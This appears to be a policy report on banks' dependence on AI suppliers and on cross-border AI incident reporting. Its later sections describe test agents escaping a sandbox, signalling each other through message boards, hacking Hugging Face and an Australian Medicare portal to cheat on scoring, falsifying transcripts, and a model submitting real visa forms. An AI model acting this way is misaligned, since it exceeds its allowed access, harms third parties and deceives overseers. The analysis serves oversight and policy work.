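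Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, returned to the June suspension in a speech on 1 October. She said that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*). She acknowledged that the suspension caused no visible disruption to the financial system (Bentzien 2026, *EZB/Lagarde*), but worried about a future in which almost every institution needs one of a few models to adjust its trading or find flaws in its systems. That seems some way off for trading. In a survey this year, only 5 percent of asset managers said they let AI make investment recommendations or trades with some autonomy.

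### The rules banks already follow

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It doesn't cap anything, but it makes a bank do several things that a sensible cap would need:

- keep a register of all its contracts for digital services
- check, before signing a contract for a critical function, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on it, or on closely connected companies, for other critical functions
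- weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers
- write and test an exit plan for each critical function that depends on a supplier

The EU's financial regulators use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole sector. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, they consider how many firms rely on a supplier, how important those firms and the functions it supports are, and how hard it would be to replace. One European authority then leads the review of each critical supplier's risk management and makes recommendations to the supplier. Banks remain responsible for keeping their own services running.

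Britain has a similar system for suppliers it calls critical third parties. The Treasury decides which suppliers to include, and the Bank of England and two other regulators set and enforce rules for the services those suppliers provide to the financial sector. The first four entered the system on 13 July 2026 (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). They were the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

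Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The EU named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, DORA's joint oversight director, Marc Andries, said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date.

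The gap is smaller than it looks, because many banks use AI models through a cloud company that regulators already oversee. Extending that oversight to the developers would let regulators examine their backups and how they handle incidents, which should make ordinary failures rarer. Oversight wouldn't have prevented the June suspension, since a European regulator can't release an American company from an American order.

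### The ECB's deadline and the Bank of England's meetings

On 7 July the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro area banks and gave them until 31 October to submit plans for defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The same day, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the warning sensible but preferred to bring people together to share what they knew. "It's not about issuing edicts," he said, according to CNA. The Bank has long given British banks firm advice on cyber defence, without public deadlines.

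The ECB's letter was mainly about fixing software flaws faster, but the ECB also told banks to check how they manage suppliers and to run exercises in which a cloud service fails, according to a summary in Mondaq (2026). Earlier in the year, supervisors were already asking banks what they would do if a cloud company or data centre became unavailable at short notice, according to people familiar with the talks (The Business Times, *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure*). The ECB plans a targeted review of cloud dependence as part of its priorities for 2027 to 2029.

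The ECB is more prescriptive than the Bank of England about what banks must do and by when, but neither has limited how much they may buy from one supplier. British regulators, however, can enforce rules on a critical supplier directly, whereas the EU's overseers mostly make recommendations. The two central banks agree about the danger. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that frontier AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through common technologies and suppliers.

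### Whether the 25 percent rule would work for AI

Banks do face a strict cap on another kind of dependence, their exposure to a single borrower. Under international standards and EU law, this exposure generally can't exceed 25 percent of a bank's core capital. Core capital is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorb the bank's losses. A bank with €10 billion of core capital could lend one company up to €2.5 billion. If the company repaid nothing, the bank would lose a quarter of its core capital but would survive.

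The rule treats two companies as one borrower if one controls the other, or if the failure of one would probably cause the other to fail. This idea would carry over well to AI, because two models that run on the same cloud can fail together. Regulators would also have to treat suppliers from the same country as connected, which the lending rule doesn't do on that basis alone.

A cap set as a percentage of capital works badly for AI suppliers. An AI supplier owes the bank almost nothing, so the bank's exposure in the ordinary sense is tiny. Regulators could instead count the expected loss from a cut-off. If losing a model cost the bank €20 million a day and a replacement took 90 days, the loss would be €1.8 billion, or 18 percent of core capital. The bank would comply with the cap and its capital could cover the loss, but without the model to screen payments, its customers might have unreliable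 payments for three months.

Splitting the work between suppliers doesn't necessarily help either. A bank that lends half as much to a company halves its possible loss. But suppose each payment has to pass identity, fraud and sanctions checks, and the bank gives each check to a different supplier. If each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that a failure stops payments rises from 5 percent with one supplier to about 14 percent with three. The bank would be much safer with two suppliers that could each do all three checks.

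Regulators could also cap each supplier's share of a bank's AI tasks at 25 percent, so the bank would need at least four suppliers. If the cap applied to countries instead, the bank could send at most half its tasks to American and Chinese models combined, and would have to use much weaker models for the rest. A supplier cap would still allow ten banks to use the same four companies, and a failure at any one of those companies would then disrupt all ten.

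A better template is the liquidity rule, which requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. An equivalent rule for AI would require a bank to show that it could run its critical functions for 30 days without any single supplier, and without hosted models from any single country. The bank could still use the best American model every day, which would also fit the ESRB's wish for better access. The June suspension lasted 18 days, well within the 30-day limit.

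### Counting suppliers, countries and clouds

Regulators would still need a quick way to spot banks that deserve a closer look. They could use the sum of squared shares, the index Akimitsu applied to the supply chain. A monopoly scores 1 on this index if regulators write shares as fractions instead of percentages.

Suppose a bank gives 70 percent of its AI tasks to one supplier, 20 percent to a second and 10 percent to a third. Its index is

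0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

The first two suppliers are American and the third is French. A single American order could stop both of the first two, so grouping the suppliers by country gives

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

If all three run their models on the same cloud, the index is 1.

| Grouped by | Shares of tasks | Index | Most that one event could stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.54 | 70% |
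| Country | 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 90% |
| Cloud company | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

The bank could lower its index by supplier without becoming safer against an American order. If it divided the first supplier's tasks equally between two American developers, the index by supplier would fall to about 0.30, but the index by country would stay at 0.82. If it instead moved the second supplier's 20 percent to another French company, the index by country would fall to 0.58, while the index by supplier would stay at 0.54.

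Banks' reliance on the same cloud providers is a practical worry. CNA reports that a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October, and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. But the ECB's November review found that large technology companies can make a bank safer, because they often have early access to the best models for cyber defence and know how to use them (CNA, *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks*, 2026). A small bank that left a big cloud provider to improve its index might therefore become easier to attack.

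The index also leaves out what the tasks are and how quickly the bank could move them. The French supplier's 10 percent might include the fraud check that every payment has to pass. A bank with an index of 0.54 that can switch suppliers in two days is in a much better position than one with three equal suppliers and an index of 0.33 that would need 90 days to replace any of them. A high index is a good reason for a supervisor to question the bank, but the index would make a poor legal limit.

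### Contract terms and technical checks

DORA also determines much of what a bank must put in its contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) lists terms on continuity of service, incidents, the return of data, termination, audits and subcontractors, with stricter terms for critical functions. During the June suspension, lawyers writing for the National Law Review (2026) focused on technical checks. They advised companies to find every tool that could call the suspended models, including third-party tools, and to check where requests would go when a model became unavailable.

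The table sorts this advice by whether it would still work if a government banned the service. The last column is an inference from what happened in June.

| Term or check | Use in an ordinary failure | Under a legal ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise of continued service | Gives the supplier a reason to keep going | Defeated, because the supplier has to obey the law |
| Prompt notice of incidents | Gives the bank time to switch | Mostly defeated, since Anthropic itself had about 90 minutes |
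| Service during a move to another supplier | Avoids a gap | Defeated for the banned model |
| Termination and return of data | Lets the bank leave | Should still work, but doesn't supply a substitute |
| Audits and disclosure of subcontractors | Reveal shared clouds | Still work, if the bank uses them beforehand |
| Map of tools and users that can reach the model | Shows what will stop | Still works, and helps the bank obey the ban |
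| Check of automatic rerouting | Keeps services running | Works only if the ban doesn't cover the substitute |
| Record of when access ended and what replaced it | Helps explain errors later | Still works, and provides evidence of compliance |

A ban defeats only the contract terms that depend on the supplier continuing to do something. A bank might still negotiate compensation for a ban, but it would have to pay for that term, and the compensation wouldn't restore the service.

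Some of the technical checks help a bank stay within the law. An order might cut off access only for a New York bank's foreign employees, and the bank could breach it if a tool kept sending an Indian engineer's requests to the banned model. The lawyers also warned that an outside supplier might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless its customer stepped in. Before using a substitute, even a lawful one, the bank may need to check it against its own policies, its promises to customers and its regulator's rules.

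A bank could test how well all this works by blocking its main model for a day. Supervisors would learn more if they asked all the large banks to do this on the same day, because a second supplier that can easily serve one bank may not have the capacity to serve ten at once.

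## What governments now tell each other about AI incidents

A bank can block its main model for a day to test whether it can manage without it, but the test won't show whether the model has broken into a computer somewhere else, because the developer holds most of that evidence. Governments have the same problem with foreign models. Some have passed laws that make developers report incidents, and others have set up channels between themselves or signed declarations about sharing. The laws specify what triggers a report and when it is due, but each requires reports only to the authorities of one jurisdiction. None of the arrangements between governments requires them to pass reports to each other.

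### Laws that make developers report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This covers American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, so the EU, unlike most dependent states, has a legal right to hear directly from foreign developers. The act also allows, but doesn't require, the EU to share confidential information with regulators elsewhere that have agreed to protect it.

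The weak point is the definition of a serious incident, which is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), this arguably leaves out the July break-in at the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway, but the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

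Under non-binding European Commission guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers that sign it five days to report a serious breach. If OpenAI could show that the act never required it to report the hack, developers that haven't signed the code could lawfully choose not to report similar hacks.

California's law, SB 53, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027 will shorten the usual period to 72 hours, but they use essentially the same narrow definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met it. A 72-hour deadline would therefore have produced few, if any, earlier reports this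 year. California can forward reports to the federal government and other American authorities, but SB 53 doesn't mention foreign ones.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts. The White House tried to fill this gap in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted that instead. It sent one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

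On 9 October, the day after Anthropic notified the State Department, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. President Trump had created the task force five days earlier, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

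This seems to fall short of the mandate that press reports described, because a task force can't create a legal duty just by issuing a statement. Eight days later, Clayton was still explaining why the task force was considering mandatory requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due within 120 days of its creation, by 1 February 2027. Developers have good reason to comply in the meantime, since the June order showed how quickly the government can shut down a product. Anthropic had also promised to report malicious activity as part of the settlement that ended that order.

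The force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reports. On 16 October the federal agencies responsible for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. It advises developers to work with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

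It also has a more useful definition than the state laws. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and those actions compromise limits or security measures the operator had set, even if nobody is hurt. Agents that escape from a test and hack another company would clearly qualify, and the visa applications probably would too. The federal definition fits recent incidents, most of which California's law misses, but it isn't backed by law.

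| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Whether the report may go abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models, to the AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Yes, to regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state emergency office | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | The law names only American recipients |
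| US task force statement | AI developers, to federal officials | An incident involving their models | Immediately | Unsettled, with the reporting process still to be designed |

Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and copies files from a bank in Indonesia, without hurting anybody. SB 53 probably wouldn't apply. The developer would be expected to tell the US government at once and, under the voluntary practices, to contact the bank. The AI Office might get a report if the developer sells the model in Europe and accepts that such a breach is reportable. None of these rules requires the developer, the US government or the EU to tell the Indonesian government. The bank could do so, but only if it knew about the theft.

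### What the institutes agreed to share

AI security institutes seem the natural route for such a warning, since they already work with developers and with each other. Governments launched a network of them at an American-led meeting in November 2024. Its members committed to share research, results from domestic tests and technical tools "as appropriate", so the institute that has the information decides whether to share it. The commitment does not specify which events require sharing or set a deadline. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that emphasizes testing methods rather than alerts.

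Britain and the United States cooperate more closely. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum for their institutes to develop common tests, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and consider exchanging staff. The memorandum also has no deadline for reporting an incident. The institutes' joint comparison of Kimi K3 in July shows that they can produce useful work together quickly, although that model's weights were public. To test unreleased models, both institutes need the developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing by the American institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had done the same by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

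Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes two questions for deciding which kinds of information the British and American institutes should give the rest of the network. The first is whether the information includes anything a company owns and wants to protect. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security.

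If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. Thurnherr calls these cases "no brainers" and includes the definition of an AI incident, such as how much damage counts and what it means for a system to cause it. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the information falls into a "gray area" and needs a case-by-case decision. Pre-release test results belong here once the model is out. If either answer is yes, the information is "high trust", and the institutes should keep it from the full network for now, though they might share it with a particular ally. Unreleased models and their test results fall into this group.

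Under this scheme, institutes would freely agree on what counts as an incident but keep most incident reports to themselves, including detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers.

Thurnherr has a reasonable argument for this. A detailed report can show a thief where a developer's defences are weak, and companies that don't trust an institute may stop sharing information with it. Thurnherr also allows for sharing less detailed versions. But the case for secrecy is much stronger for an attempt to steal a model's weights than for an agent that breaks out and attacks others. After such an attack, foreign governments need to know what the agent did to their networks, and they can learn that without a description of the developer's security. Losing companies' cooperation also matters less where the law requires them to report, as the EU's does.

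The proposal treats Britain and the United States as equals because both have frontier developers and experienced institutes, but the US government showed within 18 months that they were not equals.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain's AISI had been testing American models before their release, but the review framework that Trump ordered in June left it unclear whether this could continue. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, republished in Business Standard). The administration said it wanted to make sure American models were secure before partners received them. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing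 its new Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The news broke while Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help write one set of global principles for AI, with AISI in a leading role. Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the American request and said the two governments were working closely together. That week, Australia's prime minister also disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into files on a government website.

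Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that he had succeeded, and Narayan announced the next day that AISI would again be able to test the leading models before release. He credited a September summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

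The suspension was short, and if Washington had reviewed models first, that might only have delayed British tests. But testing is the main way a government gets its own evidence about a foreign closed model. Without it, Britain would depend on what the developer or the American government chose to say. This was also the second time, after June, that Washington restricted allies' access to models and then relented within weeks. Britain needed lobbying, and perhaps the King's help, to regain access even though its institute is the best funded of its kind, so a country with a smaller institute should expect less access.

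### Initiatives since September

The next table covers four attempts since September to get governments to share information about AI incidents directly across borders. None has a published deadline.

| Initiative | Who would tell whom | What would trigger a report | What governments have agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norwegian and Finnish leaders' call, 21 September | Governments and regional bodies would tell each other | "Serious safety incidents", without a definition | To call for shared reporting |
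| US-China channel, September | Washington and Beijing would tell each other | "AI incidents", without a public definition | To establish the channel |
| Singapore's pilot, 28 October | Interested countries and other parties would tell each other | Serious failures and near misses, in categories still to be chosen | Nothing yet, as it is a proposal |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Companies and governments would tell each other, and their peers | Serious cyber and control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | To improve existing reporting and explore whether a new mechanism would help |

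### The Nordic call and Singapore's pilot

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also ask governments to coordinate standards, including shared reporting of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

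The call is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first countries to endorse it. France and ten other countries had endorsed it by the end of October, but the two producer states, the United States and China, had not. The companies with most of the evidence are based in those two countries.

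Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October to decide what to do next. At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that countries first agree on a common set of incident categories and on the information to share about each, and then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would build a wider framework only after finding out what worked, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

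Wong wants the pilot to include near misses, as aviation reporting does. He also pointed out that information about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use the models run into serious failures too. This is a good reason for dependent states to start without waiting for Washington. A Singaporean hospital could report that a model had tried to alter a patient's record, even if no law required it and nobody came to harm. The pilot would help much less with incidents inside an American developer's tests, because no user would have seen them.

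Agreeing on incident definitions should be a fairly easy first step. Thurnherr counts them among the "no brainers", and the American agencies' definition of a control incident would make a reasonable first category.

### From the G7 to the Paris declaration

France tried to build a stronger arrangement that included the United States. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two meetings of G7 ministers in September and October to propose a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The other six countries were ready to sign a joint statement, but the United States asked them to wait for its own assessment. An American official called the plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relayed a Politico Europe report. France instead published its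 own summary of the discussion on 20 October and intends to resume talks in December.

President Macron then invited companies as well as governments to a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments signed the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States didn't sign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

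The declaration covers the right subjects. Its signatories say they are committed to information sharing and early warning systems, and they want to classify incidents the same way. These incidents include losses of control over an AI system and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover many near misses. Information could pass between a company and a government, between governments, or between companies.

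But the wording gets weaker as it gets more specific. The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A government could honour that sentence without sending a single report. Other promises are firmer. Developers commit to building ways to shut down their models, even during training, and governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels. A whistleblower might be the quickest source of news about an incident that a developer wanted to hide, but would tell only a government they trusted.

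Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Voluntary promises have been slow to produce reports. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the breach of the country's Medicare portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Agreed contact points would have easily fixed the second problem. The companies' signatures also have some value because a developer can warn Canada or Japan directly, without going through American officials. After September, though, the US government could plausibly ask a company not to give such warnings.

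In a letter sent before the first European Council meeting on AI, Finland and Estonia asked for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents. Hungary suggested a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, along with a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* described both proposals. Contact points would address a practical gap in the AI Act, since a report to the AI Office in Brussels protects a Portuguese hospital only if somebody in Portugal gets the warning and knows whom to call.

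Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation. Burnham said he would outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida later in December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December the king launched a set of principles that technology companies had helped to write, under which developers and those who deploy their models would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles were not intended to shape a future regulatory system.

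### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to discuss incidents with China than to join its allies' group. On 20 September Bessent said that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he gave no details. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington a few days later. They ended the summit without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But in separate statements, both governments said the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI.

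The purpose of the alert system the US and China are exploring is narrower than Singapore's. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could prevent a dangerous response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He would start with designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

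Sun is probably right that low trust needn't prevent an agreement, but it may stop people from using the channel or believing what they hear. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts on the existing direct line. Beijing would also find it hard to check an American assurance that an AI agent had acted on its own. Negotiators would have to settle what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the channel, two questions the investor Stephen Wu raised with the news agency AFP before the November meeting of Asia-Pacific (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

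Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel were still to be settled in the following days. Wu's questions therefore remained open two months after the leaders first agreed to the channel.

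Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, notes that the plan also leaves out the private sector. This is a serious omission because an American official could warn Beijing about a runaway agent only after the company that built it told the official. For now, the channel would depend on developers following the task force's unenforced demand for immediate disclosure.

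## Whether shared information can support incident monitoring

Governments that agree to share incident reports can only pass on what somebody already knows. In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI had evidence of this in its records for days or weeks before anyone there understood it. Better sharing between governments would have helped with the later stages of both incidents but would have done very little to shorten that first delay.

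Monitoring an incident takes roughly six steps:

1. Somebody detects that a model has done something unusual.
2. Somebody recognises that it is serious enough to report.
3. The developer or the victim notifies the people who need to know.
4. Investigators find out what happened and why.
5. Somebody warns others who could suffer the same thing.
6. The developer and the victim correct what went wrong.

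### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents could install software through an internal package store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used the store to leave each other messages and exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, where they ran their own code on production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

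METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat on it.

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to recognise the problem:

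- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, told its maker about the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

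Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, KQED reported, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alarm, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

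Each company had half the evidence, and they made the connection within a day of comparing it. This is a good argument for sharing technical details early, even before anyone knows who is responsible.

Neither California nor the EU had a rule that clearly required a report. At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state's law has four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and that this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet.

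METR's findings, published a month later, make it easier to argue that deception occurred. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. But METR needed days of access to OpenAI's records to establish this, and a state official would normally need a report before starting such an inquiry. A law should therefore not require proof of deception before the first report.

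The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to EU officials, OpenAI notified them before going public, as did Anthropic after similar incidents of its own. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. By early December it had sent only requests for information, although Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January (Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*).

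### The Medicare breach

On 19 June, Australian time, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

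The government didn't notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox and spent several days confirming the flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

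OpenAI said it had spent the month before the email "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings (Fischer and Presta). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the inquiry would ask why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

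OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the agent's breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the news took 9 more to reach the people in charge. If an agreement had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovery and given it an official to call at any hour, the total delay would have fallen from 92 days to about 57. The breach would still have gone unnoticed for the first 54 or so.

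### Where an agreement would help

The table compares the two cases step by step. The last column is an inference from what went wrong.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare | What an agreement could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | The victim noticed within days | Nobody noticed for about 54 days | Warnings that prompt others to search their records |
| Recognise | OpenAI's staff underrated three signs | OpenAI logged the breach in August | A shared definition that covers escapes without harm |
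| Notify | OpenAI called the day it found the link | OpenAI took 29 days, then used a public inbox | A deadline and a named contact |
| Investigate | OpenAI, with METR's limited review | OpenAI and the Australian government | Rights to the developer's records, if its government agrees |
| Warn others | OpenAI went public the next day | Australia went public in late September | A quick private alert to other governments |
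| Correct | OpenAI rebuilt its test systems | Services Australia worked on the flaw | Checks that promised fixes happen |

Notification is the easiest step to improve. Recognition is harder because staff have to apply any definition to confusing evidence. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. A rule that always required staff to report such behaviour would have given them less discretion to continue.

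Sharing can also improve detection, though indirectly. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the disclosure probably prompted the search. If so, one company's warning led a competitor to find incidents it had missed. OpenAI gave that warning publicly without any agreement, so a sharing agreement would matter most when a company is willing to tell governments but not the public.

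### What people abroad can see

People other than the developer can notice many of a model's failures once it is in use, and Singapore's proposed pilot would build on their reports.

Some harms from everyday use are visible only in aggregate, though. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but a doctor would see such people one at a time. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls such harms "standing conditions" and proposes that governments watch for an abnormal change in their rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Governments would need regular, comparable figures from several developers to do this, but they now have only occasional figures that each company defines for itself.

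Training and internal testing are much harder to monitor from outside. Both of the breaches above began there, and outsiders could see only what the agents did after they reached the internet, though sometimes that is a lot. Four independent researchers found that between 11 May and 2 July more than 3,000 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard, making 14,666 edits. OpenAI has since sent the Commission an incident report about it, although the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026)). But when an agent tried and failed to break out through Artifactory on 8 May, it left no trace outside the company, so foreign governments have no evidence of that near miss to share.

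Outside reviewers can fill some of this gap, but the developer sets the terms. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, excluded its own response to the incident from the review, and could redact anything non-public. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published report to 30. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

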